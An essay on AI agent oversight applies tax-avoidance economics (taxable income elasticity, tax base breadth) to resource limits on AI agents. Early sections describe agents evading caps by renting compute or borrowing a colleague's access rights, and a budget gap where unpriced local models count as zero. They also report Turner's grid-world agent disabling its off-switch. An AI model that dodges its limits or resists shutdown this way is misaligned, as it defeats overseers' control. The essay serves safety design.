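# Avoidance elasticity and tax base broadening as a model for limits on an AI agent's power

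## Limits on an AI agent's resources and the tax terms needed to study them

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a task over many steps, such as searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages and sometimes spending money. Whoever deploys an agent can put a resource limit on it, meaning a cap or a penalty on things that are easy to count, such as dollars, computing time or access rights. The agent may then substitute resources that the limit doesn't count. Suppose a company caps the compute (processing capacity) that an agent owns. The agent may own very little compute but rent more by the hour from a cloud provider, and borrow a colleague's access rights to reach systems closed to it. It would stay well under the cap while being able to do about as much as before, or more.

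Tax authorities have long had the same problem. When a government raises a tax rate, reported income usually falls. Economists found that much of the fall comes from people moving income into forms the tax doesn't cover, while their actual earnings change little. They also found that how much income people move depends on what the tax covers and how the government enforces it, so a government can partly control the size of the response. If the same holds for AI agents, a designer who sees an agent get around a limit learns about the limit's coverage and enforcement as well as about the agent.

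### Why designers want to restrain power, and why they count other things

Power here means an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whatever its goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the standard reason for worrying about it. Power helps with nearly any objective, almost by definition, so an agent that plans well and understands its situation will tend to have a reason to acquire some, even if nobody asked it to. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options open to an agent, and lists money, compute, infrastructure, energy, skilled labor and social influence among the things that supply options. OpenAI, for example, trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated room, rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. The players earned nothing for handling the blocks and ramps in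 the room, yet both teams learned to take control of them, because whichever team held them tended to win.

Carlsmith treats this tendency as an empirical claim that could fail in particular cases. For example, a system running an electrical grid might have a faulty goal and wrongly send power to only one of two towns, without considering a plan to acquire anything. Still, Turner (2022) gives the tendency some mathematical support in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proving that in a range of formal settings most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent running and its options open. Some developers will also want systems that acquire power because such systems are more useful, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) point out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

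One way to limit an agent's power is by instruction. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid gathering more resources, influence or capability than the current task needs, even when a user tries to give them an unsafe amount. This works to the extent that the model internalizes the guidance. A limit that holds regardless of the model's values must be set on some quantity.

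Power is hard to measure because it covers everything an agent could do, most of which it never does. The best-known formal measure, empowerment, measures how much information an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe, so an agent whose choices make a large difference to the future scores high. Turner objects that the score can jump depending on how many steps ahead one looks, which is an arbitrary choice. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a version of the measure from text records of what agents did, averaged over the situations their own behavior led them into. That is progress, but an access right that an agent holds and never uses would presumably have little effect on such an average, and unused access rights are a large part of what worries people.

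Turner's own proposal goes after the "could" directly. It penalizes an agent for changing what it would be able to achieve. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and writes Q_i(s, a) for the best score the agent could go on to get on goal i after taking action a in situation s. The penalty for the action is then

Σ_i | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅) |,

where ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent receives its ordinary task reward minus a scaled multiple of this sum. The absolute value matters: gains in ability cost as much as losses. An agent that dodges shutdown becomes better able to do almost everything, so a rule against losses alone would let it. In Turner's small grid worlds, the variant that counted only losses did disable its off-switch, while the full version accepted shutdown.

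As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough in those grids. But the method requires Q_i for every goal, which a program can learn by trial and error in a toy world but is far harder to learn for an agent with a browser and a payment card. Turner says that the thesis contains no reliable way to stop agents from seeking power. Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal for research on "power aversion" has the same gap. They suggest penalizing agents that seek power and using separate models to predict, before a task begins, what types of power it requires and how much. They rated the area among the most important and most neglected on their list, but left the question of how to measure power to future researchers.

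So designers instead use power proxies, which are countable things that stand in for power. The evidence is strongest for compute, and much of it comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the same agents' allowance from 1 million to 10 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert around 20 hours.

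The proxy is uneven, though. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving before using up its usual token allowance, and newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones. A fixed token cap therefore permits more capability each year.

### What existing limits count

Developers already limit the resources AI agents can use, mostly to control spending. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a spending cap that Anthropic offers for agents that run without a human watching. The developer sets a maximum in dollars for one session. Anthropic's platform adds up the cost of every token at public list prices, including tokens used by subagents (helper agents that the first one starts), and pauses the session when the total reaches the cap. The platform checks the total between requests, so in Avilla's demonstration a ten-cent cap stopped the agent at twelve cents.

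The software company Docker offers something similar for agents that run on its tools, with separate ceilings on money, tokens and working time. Docker anticipated that an agent could switch its spending to subagents, so they all draw on one shared allowance. Docker's *Budget* explains that if each subagent had its own allowance, an agent could multiply its spending just by starting more of them, and the ceiling "would mean nothing" for the jobs that most need one.

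The two products make different decisions about what to count when the same agent uses a model with no public price, such as one running on a company's own machines. Anthropic refuses to start a session that could use such a model. Docker allows the run with a warning and counts the model's cost as zero unless the user has entered a price. If a Docker user caps only money, work on an unpriced local model therefore doesn't count toward the limit. There is no evidence that agents are exploiting this.

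Other limits restrict machines or permissions. AWS's *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance* shows how to divide a cluster of computers by whole machines or by individual resources. This general-purpose quota would apply to an agent's jobs as it does to anyone else's. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works under scoped permissions. "Allow" rules let it use a tool freely, "ask" rules make it wait for a person to confirm, and "deny" rules forbid the tool and override the other two.

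Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a payment token with a maximum amount, an expiry date and a named seller. The agent that issues the token sets the maximum, so the token mostly limits what the seller can collect rather than what the agent can spend.

Each limit divides the resources an agent can use into counted resources, which the limit measures, and uncounted resources, which it does not measure but which serve the agent just as well. For example, Anthropic's session cap counts tokens but not purchases the agent makes with a payment token.

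### The tax vocabulary, with one household

The tax base is the income, spending or property to which a tax applies, and the rate is the share of the base that the government takes. A deduction is an amount that the law lets a taxpayer subtract from the base before calculating the tax. For example, if a household earns $100,000 in salary and can deduct the $10,000 a year it pays in mortgage interest, its taxable income is $90,000. Under a flat income tax of 30%, it owes $27,000.

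Next, suppose an employer offers to cut the salary by $15,000 and provide a car instead, and the law does not treat the car as income. Taxable income drops to $75,000 and the tax to $22,500. The car is a shelter, a form of income that is counted lightly or not at all. Using a shelter is avoidance, which is legal. If one of the couple also repairs bicycles for cash at weekends and leaves the $5,000 off the tax return, that is evasion, which is illegal. If the other gives up an evening shift because too little of the pay is left after tax, that is neither avoidance nor evasion. Economists call it a real response, since the household now earns less.

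If the household took the $15,000 as salary, it would keep $10,500 after the 30% tax, so it gains from taking the car instead if it values the car at more than $10,500. At a 40% rate, the threshold falls to $9,000, and some cars that were not worth the swap become worth it. If the government instead keeps the rate at 30% but counts the car as $15,000 of income, the household gains only if it values the car at more than $15,000, in which case it might have bought one anyway. This change in the law removes the avoidance even though the household's tastes stay the same.

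The tax terms also apply fairly well to an AI agent. Its rented compute corresponds to the company car. Using a colleague's access rights is avoidance if the rules permit it and evasion if the agent stole the password. Two numbers describe a limit, much as they describe a tax. Strictness (t) is the tax rate or, for an agent, the share of a counted resource's value that a penalty removes. Breadth (b) is the share of everything relevant that the measure counts, from 0 to 1. A limit that counts $60 of every $100 worth of resources useful to an agent has a breadth of 0.6.

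Economists summarize the response to a tax as an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in reported income when the share that people keep changes by one percent. A similar measurement for an AI agent might show that it switches heavily from resources that a limit counts to ones that it doesn't. The amount of switching could be a fact about the agent, like its skill at chess, or something the designer partly chooses by deciding what to count. If it is a fact about the agent, heavy switching is a reason to give up on strict limits, because they hamper the agent's work and restrain it little. If the designer partly chooses it, the first thing to try is a broader measure, which may weaken the case against strict limits.

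### Who has compared agents with taxpayers

Earlier work has loosely compared AI to tax avoidance. In the essay *Hacking the Tax Code* (2020), security expert Schneier treats loopholes as vulnerabilities in the tax code, avoidance strategies as exploits, and tax attorneys as the hackers who look for them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the link to AI explicit, likening reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well by exploiting gaps in its instructions, to a corporation whose lawyers find legal ways around its taxes. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) catalogs ways that companies, rather than AI systems, might sidestep the European Union's AI Act, and notes earlier work that calls the Act's compute thresholds a gameable proxy.

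*The AI Economist* (2020) describes artificial agents that learned to avoid tax in a simulated economy, where they earned income and paid tax over ten periods. When the top rates were lower than the rates below them, the agents learned on their own to alternate between high and low earnings, which cut their average tax compared with a steady income. The purpose of the simulation was to find good taxes for an economy, not to restrain the agents.

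Other papers have applied economic theory to AI more formally. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) uses the theory of contracts that cannot cover every case. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) uses elasticities and the tax base, but to study how to tax people who let an AI agent make their working decisions rather than how to limit the agent's power.

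Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) come closer in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They train a model alongside an auditor, using the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offense against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. In tax terms, this is a theory of evasion. It is less useful against an agent that moves to resources the limit doesn't cover, because an auditor checking that agent against the rules would find no violation.

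None of these works examines whether what a limit counts affects how much an agent switches, and no other published work appears to either. The case for applying the tax model to AI agents has to combine research on taxpayers with research on agents, and a premise that economists have tested on taxpayers may still be false of agents.

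## The elasticity of taxable income

The elasticity of taxable income (e) is the percentage change in reported income divided by the percentage change in 1 − t, the share that people keep of an extra dollar. With z for reported taxable income, the exact definition is

e = [(1 − t) / z] × [dz / d(1 − t)].

The formula uses 1 − t rather than t because someone deciding whether to earn another taxable dollar cares how much of it they will keep. If the flat tax rate on the household that reports $90,000 rises from 30% to 37%, the share it keeps falls by 10%, from 0.70 to 0.63. If the household then reports $85,500, or 5% less, its elasticity is 5/10 = 0.5.

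Suppose also that $900 of the missing $4,500 is pay from an evening shift one of the couple gave up, and the other $3,600 is salary the employer now provides as an untaxed car. Then the real response accounts for 0.1 of the elasticity and the avoidance elasticity is 0.4, but the tax return shows only their combined effect.

Estimating e for a whole country is harder, because incomes change for many reasons besides tax. The usual method compares groups whose tax rates changed by different amounts. *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax* (Feldstein, 1999) describes such a comparison for the 1986 US tax reform. The reform cut the rate for the most heavily taxed group from about 50% to about 28%, which raised the share they kept by 42.2%. For the next group down, the share kept rose by 25.6%. Reported incomes in the two groups grew by 44.8% and 20.3%. Dividing the gap in income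 growth, 24.5 points, by the gap in the share kept, 16.6 points, gives an elasticity of 1.48. Two other pairings of groups gave 1.25 and 1.04.

These numbers are probably too high. The method assumes that the groups' incomes would have grown equally without the reform, but globalization, new technology and financial markets may have been raising top incomes at the same time, as Bakija (2011) points out in *The Taxable Income Elasticity and the Implications of Tax Evasion*. By 2009, 0.5 was in the middle to upper part of the range of estimates, according to a review by Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2009), *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*. Researchers still don't agree on a figure. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, pooled 1,720 estimates from 61 studies and found that the results depend on the choice of method and that selective reporting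 is common.

### Real change, avoidance and retiming

The economist Joel Slemrod adds retiming, in which people take the same income on a different date, as a third kind of response alongside real responses and avoidance.

After studying the large US tax changes of the 1980s, Slemrod (2002), in *Tax Systems*, ranked timing as the most responsive to taxes, followed by avoidance and then real behavior. Labor supply, saving and investment barely changed. Most of the jump in high earners' reported income after 1986 came from changes in timing and from moving income between the corporate and personal taxes.

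The 1986 reform also raised the top tax rate on capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, from 20% to 28% starting in 1987. Investors rushed to sell before the end of 1986, a well-known example of retiming. Slemrod even found signs in estate tax returns that the timing of deaths responds to changes in the estate tax, though heirs may be adjusting some of the dates they report.

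Moving income from one year to another can make an elasticity look much larger than it is. Suppose the household's $90,000 includes a $9,000 bonus due each January, and the tax rate will rise from 30% to 37% on January 1. If the employer agrees to pay the next bonus in December, reported income is $99,000 in the last year of the old rate and $81,000 in the first year of the new one, a fall of 18%. A researcher comparing those two years would calculate an elasticity of about 1.8, even though the household earned and reported $180,000 over the two years, the same total as if the bonus had been paid in January.

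### Feldstein's argument

A tax costs taxpayers more than the government collects, because people change their behavior to reduce what they owe and those changes are also costly. Economists call the difference deadweight loss, or waste. They used to estimate it mainly from changes in labor supply and saving, which respond little to tax. In 1964 Arnold Harberger put the waste from taxing labor income at only about 2.5% of the revenue. Feldstein argued that these estimates left out most of the response, and that changes in reported income alone would capture all of it. Kopczuk (2025) explains why in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*.

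The household can avoid tax by taking some of its salary as a company car. At a 30% rate, it saves 30 cents in tax for each dollar of salary it swaps for a dollar's worth of car. If it values the first dollar's worth at 90 cents, that swap costs it only 10 cents. It values each further dollar's worth less, and it stops swapping when the next one is worth only 70 cents to it. At that point, the cost of avoiding tax on one more dollar is 30 cents, which equals the tax rate.

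The same holds for work. If an extra shift pays $100 and the household keeps $70 after tax, it turns the shift down when the free time is worth more than $70. Turning down a borderline shift trades $100 of output for free time worth $70, a loss of $30, or 30 cents per dollar. The last dollar by which a household reduces its taxable income therefore wastes 30 cents, whatever method it uses. Kopczuk's examples of such methods are working less, hiring accountants and "donating to kittens."

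If the government raises the rate from 30% to 31%, a household that changed nothing would pay $900 more. With an elasticity of 0.5, the household instead reports about $643 less. It was almost indifferent about reporting those dollars, so moving them barely helps it and it is still about $900 worse off (an application of the envelope theorem). The government gains the $900 but loses 30 cents on each of the 643 dollars, or $193, which leaves it with $707. Nobody receives the remaining $193, so it is waste. The waste from a small tax increase is the tax rate times the fall in reported income, and an economist can calculate it without knowing anything about cars or shifts.

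Feldstein reached this result through relative prices. In his model, what a person can spend on ordinary consumption is

C = (1 − t)[w(1 − L) − E − D],

where w is what they would earn by working all the time, L is the share of time they take off, E is untaxed pay such as fringe benefits, and D is deductible spending. Giving up a dollar's worth of L, E or D always buys 1 − t dollars of C. The tax makes ordinary consumption more expensive compared with the other three but leaves their prices relative to one another unchanged. Economists can therefore treat the three as a single good, and only the total that people move into it matters.

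For the tax as a whole, the waste is roughly

½ × t² × e × z / (1 − t).

The formula includes the half because the cost to people of moving each dollar rises from almost nothing for the first to the full tax rate for the last. Feldstein estimated the waste at $181 billion, or 32% of income tax revenue, using US tax returns adjusted to 1994 incomes and the lowest of his three elasticities, 1.04. That share is about twelve times Harberger's. The estimate is proportional to the elasticity, so using 0.5 would roughly halve it.

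### What the argument assumes

Kopczuk calls the idea "almost shocking in its simplicity" and lists many things it leaves out. It holds only if taxpayers know what each option costs them and adjust in small steps. A business that changes its whole legal form to get a lower rate is not adjusting in small steps, so a slight change in the rate can move a large amount of revenue at once.

The missing income must also not reappear in another year or under another tax, because the government would then recover part of the loss. The taxpayers' response must not benefit or harm anyone else either. Saez and colleagues give an extreme example in which all the missing income goes to charity. If each donated dollar brings society an extra benefit equal to the tax rate, raising the tax causes no waste.

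Income effects are a further complication, because a tax increase makes people poorer, and poorer people may choose to work more. A fixed bill of the same size would have that effect too, so it isn't part of the waste, and the formula needs an elasticity that excludes it. Saez and colleagues assume that income effects are negligible, for lack of compelling evidence that they matter. *Is the elasticity of taxable income mostly an income effect?* (Dufour-Simard, Michaud and Smart, 2025) casts doubt on this. Its results suggest that high earners respond more strongly mainly because of income effects, or because tax reforms are more visible to them, and less because they are inherently more willing to substitute away from taxable income. If so, high earners' large elasticities overstate the waste from taxing them.

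Finally, the argument takes the elasticity as given, although it depends partly on what the tax base includes. The argument also treats everything a taxpayer gives up to avoid tax as a loss to society.

### What a dollar of revenue costs

Under these assumptions, the elasticity tells a government what it costs taxpayers to raise one more dollar. A small increase in a flat tax, dt, takes z × dt from taxpayers. Reported income falls by e × z × dt / (1 − t), and the government loses t on each of those dollars. So for every dollar that taxpayers lose, the government receives 1 − te/(1 − t), and the cost of an extra dollar of revenue is

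1 / (1 − te/(1 − t)).

For the household at 30%, this comes to $1.27, which is the $900 it lost divided by the $707 the government gained. The cost rises steeply with both the tax rate and the elasticity:

| Elasticity (e) | Cost at t = 20% | Cost at t = 40% | Cost at t = 60% | Rate that raises the most revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $1.05 | $1.15 | $1.43 | 83% |
| 0.5 | $1.14 | $1.50 | $4.00 | 67% |
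| 1.04 | $1.35 | $3.26 | revenue falls | 49% |

At a 40% tax rate, lowering the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts the waste per extra dollar of revenue from 50 cents to about 15. The last column gives the revenue-maximizing flat rate, which is 1/(1 + e), the rate at which te/(1 − t) equals 1. If the elasticity is the same at every tax rate, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the revenue-maximizing rate from 67% to 83%. Few economists would recommend a rate that high, because the waste per extra dollar grows without limit as the rate approaches the maximum.

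Raising only the top rate costs more per dollar of revenue than raising a flat tax. The government collects the extra tax only on income above a threshold, but high earners cut their reported income as much as if the increase applied to all of it. For the top 1% of Americans in 2006, who faced a 35% rate, Saez and colleagues calculate that an extra dollar of revenue would cost $1.76 if the elasticity were 0.5, compared with $1.37 under the flat-tax formula.

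With a higher elasticity, a rate increase can reduce revenue. Feldstein considered a couple with a taxable income of $180,000, whose top rate rose from 31% to 38.9% in 1993 on income above $140,000. They would have owed $3,160 more if their taxable income had stayed the same. Feldstein's elasticity of 1.04 implies that they would report about $20,000 less and leave the government about $4,200 worse off. This projection now looks too pessimistic. Slemrod notes that evidence from the 1990 and 1993 increases led economists to lower their estimates of the elasticity.

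Companies' elasticities also vary widely from country to country. *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (2026) applies one method to tax returns from sixteen countries and finds values from 0.08 to 1.9, with an average of 0.79. The same corporate tax reform could therefore raise very different amounts of revenue in different countries.

### Chetty's objection

In Feldstein's result, everything people give up to hide a dollar counts as waste. Chetty (2009) objects in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?* that part of it goes to someone else. Bakija gives the example of a tax evader who hides a dollar by paying 15 cents in real costs, such as a suitcase to carry cash, and faces an expected fine of 5 cents (the fine times the chance of getting caught). Hiding the dollar costs the evader 20 cents but society only 15, because the government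 receives the fine and can use it to lower other people's taxes.

Some legal avoidance works the same way. An executive who takes part of their pay as a better office has to share the benefits with colleagues and leave the office to a successor. The office is worth less to the executive than it cost, but other people get some of the difference.

Chetty adjusts Feldstein's formula to allow for this. Let μ be the share of the cost of hiding the last dollar that is a real cost, with the rest a transfer to someone else. The waste from a small tax increase is then

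t × [μ × (fall in reported income) + (1 − μ) × (fall in actual earnings)].

When the household's tax rate rose from 30% to 31%, its reported income fell by $643. Suppose a fifth of this, $129, was a fall in actual earnings. The waste is $193, as Feldstein would say, if all the costs of hiding income are real, but only $39 if they are all transfers.

The size of μ depends on the shelter. Chetty's working paper (2008) gives rough estimates. Doing business in cash costs perhaps 2–4% of each transaction, judging by what firms pay credit card companies to avoid it. An offshore account holding $1 million costs about 0.2% of the balance, and a trust of the same size about 2%. The top US tax rate was then roughly 40%. These are average costs that leave out some risks and legal fees, so the cost of hiding the last dollar could be considerably higher. For people who buy a bigger house than they want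 because mortgage interest is deductible, the cost of sheltering the last dollar likely equals the full tax rate.

If sheltering is so cheap, we would expect people to do more of it. Fines and other transfers are one reason they don't. The published version of Chetty's paper adds that some people overestimate what sheltering would cost them. Feldstein's link between the tax rate and the waste also fails when people make this mistake.

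The correction can be large. Bakija describes research on Russia's switch to a flat income tax, after which people reported much more income, largely because they evaded less. The waste from the tax equals 13.1% of revenue if all the costs of evasion use up real resources, and 3.9% if they are all transfers. In the table's example of a 40% rate and an elasticity of 0.5, raising an extra dollar of revenue would cost society $1.00 rather than $1.50 if the whole response were sheltering and all its costs were transfers.

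Chetty's objection applies to the waste, but the elasticity still matters for revenue. Governments collect no income tax on a hidden dollar, whether its owner hid it with a lawyer's help or by risking a fine, so they still need the elasticity to predict how much a rate increase will raise. Leaving fines aside, a flat income tax still raises the most revenue at a rate of 1/(1 + e). Chetty adds that a government may want to reduce sheltering even when sheltering wastes nothing, because stiffer penalties could be a more efficient way to raise money than higher tax rates.

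## Why the elasticity is partly a policy choice

In a 1975 book, the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket, where the leak is the waste from taxation. He asked how much water people would be willing to lose before they stopped carrying it, as the think tank Equitable Growth recounts in *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket*.

Okun's question takes the holes in the bucket as given. Slemrod (1994), in *Fixing the leak in Okun's bucket*, replied that a government can pay to repair them. It should stop when the next repair costs more than the water it saves. Slemrod used a simple example to show that a government that overlooks repairs may badly misjudge how progressive its tax rates should be, meaning how much more heavily they should fall on the rich.

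Most of the ways people reduce their tax depend on particular rules. How much people evade depends on how often the government audits them. How easily a business can switch from the corporate tax to the personal one depends on who may choose which form. How long investors hold shares to put off capital gains tax depends partly on whether the tax still applies after they die. Labor supply is the response that depends most on people's preferences, but even that may vary with rules such as limits on the working week.

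Kopczuk therefore calls the elasticity of taxable income "not a structural parameter", meaning it can change when policy does. Robert Lucas made a similar point about macroeconomics in 1976, warning forecasters that behavior measured under one policy might not continue under another. Lucas treated this dependence on policy as a source of error, but a tax authority can also use it to change how taxpayers respond on purpose.

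The elasticity matters so much because the best tax rate depends on it. In the standard theory of a flat income tax, the best rate satisfies

t / (1 − t) = −cov(z, g) / (e × average z),

where z is a person's taxable income and g is the value that society places on giving that person one more dollar. The covariance, cov(z, g), is negative if society would rather give the dollar to someone poor, and it is further from zero the more unequal incomes are. Suppose the best rate is 40% when the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity halves and the covariance stays the same, t/(1 − t) doubles and the best rate rises to 57%. The true rise would be smaller, since redistribution narrows the gaps that the covariance measures.

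### Three effects of a policy instrument

In 2002, Kopczuk and Slemrod published a model in which a government chooses the elasticity as well as the tax rate. They divide the benefits of any instrument other than the rate, such as audits, into three parts.

More audits affect taxpayers directly, for example by taking up honest people's time. They also bring in revenue at the existing elasticity, by finding income that some people would have hidden at any tax rate. Finally, they lower the elasticity itself, because when hiding income is riskier, people will hide less of it the next time the rate goes up. The government should add audits until the three effects of one more audit add up to its cost.

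The third effect makes an audit different from a tax increase, because it makes the tax rate a better tool. Write m for the amount of auditing. For one taxpayer, the third effect is worth

∫₀ᵗ [u × z / (1 − u)] × (−∂e/∂m) du,

where u runs through every tax rate from zero up to the current one. At each step up, the taxpayer reports less income and the government loses u on each missing dollar. A lower elasticity saves part of that loss. The terms for high rates are the largest, so auditing does more good under a strict tax than under a lenient one.

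If the elasticity is the same at every tax rate, the integral equals the percentage cut in the elasticity times the total waste from the tax. If Feldstein's figure of $181 billion for the waste from the US income tax were right, a measure that cut the elasticity by a tenth would be worth about $18 billion a year through this effect alone.

### A model in which the tax base sets the elasticity

To get definite results, the two economists then chose one instrument, the breadth of the tax base. In their model, people buy a continuum of goods, so many that no single one matters. The government taxes the income people spend on some goods and lets them deduct what they spend on the others. Breadth (b) is the share of their budget that goes to the taxed goods. Everyone works a fixed amount, so people can respond to the tax only by switching from taxed goods to untaxed ones, which makes the whole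 elasticity avoidance elasticity.

People in the model have Cobb-Douglas preferences, which means that they spend a fixed share of their budget on each good whatever its price. If a good doubles in price, they buy half as much. With these preferences, the elasticity is

e = 1 − b.

For consumers with the same tastes, a tax that covers 60% of spending has an elasticity of 0.4, and one that covers 90% has an elasticity of 0.1.

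This is the elasticity without income effects, which the calculation of waste requires. The distinction matters because income effects can hide a household's response to a tax rate. Suppose a household earns $100,000 and spends $40,000 of it on deductible goods. Its taxable income is $60,000, so at a 30% rate it pays $18,000 in tax and has $42,000 left for taxed goods. If the rate rises to 37%, taxed goods become relatively more expensive, which pushes the household toward deductible ones. But the household is also poorer, so it cuts back on both. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, the two effects cancel and taxable income stays at $60,000, so an economist would see no response in the household's tax returns.

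To isolate the switching, suppose someone gives the household about $4,100, just enough to make up for the higher tax. The household then spends $42,600 on deductible goods, and its taxable income falls to $57,400. It keeps 10% less of an extra dollar than before and its taxable income is about 4% lower, so the elasticity is about 0.4.

Tax is harder to avoid when few goods are untaxed. If the only untaxed good were haircuts, a household could escape a little tax by having more haircuts, but it would soon have as many as it wanted. If housing, travel and restaurant meals were also untaxed, it could shift a large part of its budget without giving up much.

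The exact result, e = 1 − b, depends on the preferences. The model also has a more general version, in which σ measures how readily people substitute one good for another:

e = σ × [1 − b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − t)^(1 − σ))].

Setting σ to 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas result. At a tax rate of 30%, the formula gives these elasticities:

| How readily people switch (σ) | b = 0.3 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
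| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 0.98 | 0.27 |

Both tastes and policy affect the elasticity. People who switch very readily (σ = 2) respond less to a tax that covers 90% of their spending than people who switch reluctantly (σ = 0.5) respond to one that covers 30%. An economist who measured only the response could easily misjudge which group was keener to avoid tax.

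### How broad the base should be

In the model, administrative cost is the reason not to tax everything, even if a broader base always lowers the elasticity. Some goods are easier to tax than others, and the government starts with the easiest, so each further expansion of the base costs more than the last.

The benefit of expanding the tax base is easiest to see for a single good. Suppose a household spends a dollar on a deductible good. At a 30% tax rate, the deduction saves it 30 cents, so the good costs it 70 cents. If the government ends the deduction, the household cuts its purchases to 70 cents' worth. It pays 21 cents more for what it still buys, and it valued the purchases it gives up at about 4 cents more than it used to pay for them. It loses 25 cents in all, while the government collects 30 cents more. The government can return the 30 cents by lowering the tax rate, which leaves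 the household 5 cents better off.

The household gains because the deduction had been leading it to buy things that it valued at less than they cost to produce. The government should keep broadening the base until the administrative cost of taxing one more dollar of spending uses up this gain. In symbols, the best base satisfies

A′(b) = (t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t)) × (Y − T).

A(b) is the cost per person of administering a tax of breadth b, and A′(b) is the rate at which that cost rises with b. Y is average income. T is a lump-sum tax, the same amount for everyone, and a negative T is a payment from the government. The first bracket is the gain per dollar of newly taxed spending. It is 0.050 at a 30% tax rate, which is the 5 cents in the example, and 0.153 at a 50% rate.

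A broader base is therefore worth about three times as much under the stricter tax. If Y − T is $100,000, bringing one more percent of spending into the base is worth $50 per household at the 30% rate and $153 at the 50% rate. If this costs the government $100 per household, it should do it only at the higher rate. For low rates, the bracket is close to t²/2, the same factor that makes the waste from a tax grow with the square of its rate.

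Much of this gain comes from the lower elasticity. With a 30% tax on 60% of spending, the change in elasticity accounts for about 68% of the gain from broadening. With a 50% tax on 90% of spending, it accounts for about 113%, so the other effects of broadening add up to a loss. In that case, a government that ignored the change in elasticity would wrongly conclude that its base was already too broad.

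### The trap of taking the base as given

A government in this model makes two decisions that economists had earlier studied separately. James Mirrlees and his successors asked how much a government should redistribute with a given tax base. Shlomo Yitzhaki and John Wilson asked how broad the base should be for a given amount of redistribution. Each question gives a curve on a graph with the breadth of the base on the horizontal axis and income tax revenue on the vertical axis. More income tax revenue means more redistribution, because the government can use it to cut the lump-sum tax or make equal payments to everyone.

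Both curves slope upward because a broader base makes redistribution less wasteful, and more redistribution makes a broader base more valuable. The best tax system is at O, where the curves cross.

Suppose the government starts at A, with a narrow base and more redistribution than is best for that base. It measures the elasticity, finds it high, and lowers the tax rate. This takes it to D, the best it can do with its existing base. But O has a broader base and more redistribution than A. So the government moved the tax rate in the wrong direction, even though it measured the elasticity and applied the standard theory correctly.

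A small example shows how this can happen. Half of all households earn $40,000 and half earn $160,000. The government pays out the whole income tax in equal amounts to every household, and it considers a 1% gain in living standards equally valuable for rich and poor. It can tax up to 80% of spending at negligible cost, and taxing any more is impractical. The model then gives these results:

| Tax system | Breadth (b) | Elasticity (e) | Tax rate | Consumption of a poorer household |
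|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: starting point | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% | $50,800 |
| D: best rate for the existing base | 0.4 | 0.6 | 37% | $48,900 |
| O: best rate and base | 0.8 | 0.2 | 46% | $62,000 |

A government that considers only the rate will cut it from 45% to 37% and leave poorer households with less. It would do better to double the base and leave the rate almost unchanged.

A government can fall into the trap even if it knows the base can change. If it considers broadening the base but assumes the elasticity would stay the same, it will underestimate the benefit of a broader base and overestimate the waste from redistributing with one. It could then end up with a base that is too narrow and even less redistribution than at A. Conversely, if the base is too broad to begin with, the low elasticity makes redistribution look cheaper than it is once the government counts the cost of administering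 that base.

In the model, a more egalitarian society should have both a broader tax base and more redistribution. With Cobb-Douglas preferences, it should therefore also have a lower elasticity. If people switch between goods more readily than Cobb-Douglas preferences imply, the base should still be broader, but the tax rate may change too, and a higher rate can raise the elasticity by more than the broader base lowers it.

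The second proposition is that if extending the tax base becomes more expensive, the government should have a narrower base and redistribute less. Cheaper administration has the opposite effect, so better record-keeping could justify more redistribution even if nobody's views about fairness changed. Broad measurement also takes effort for a designer who limits an AI agent's resources, though the amount may be very different.

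The two economists use the model to suggest an interpretation of recent US history. The 1986 reform cut tax rates, broadened the base and restricted shelters, which probably lowered the elasticity. A lower elasticity makes redistribution cheaper, so it then made sense for Congress to raise the top rates in 1990 and 1993. They offer this as speculation and acknowledge that many other things influence tax laws.

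The model's weakest assumption is probably that everyone divides their spending in the same proportions, because then ending a deduction never hurts the poor more than the rich or the sick more than the healthy. *Redistribution when Avoidance Behavior is Heterogeneous* (Kopczuk, 2001) lets people with the same earning ability differ in how much tax they avoid. Taxable income can then help identify who needs support, and the best tax system may keep some avoidance schemes that look wasteful. For example, if people with the same earning ability differ mainly in their medical bills, a deduction for those bills directs money to those who need it, even though it also encourages some unnecessary treatment.

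### Separating the elasticity at the top

The 2002 model leaves out work, so policy can change all of its elasticity. To set a real tax rate, a government needs to know how much of the elasticity it can remove. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2014) divides the elasticity for the highest earners into the real response (e₁), avoidance (e₂) and bargaining over pay (e₃). When top tax rates are low, executives gain more from pressing for a raise, and in this model any raise they win without producing more comes out of other people's incomes.

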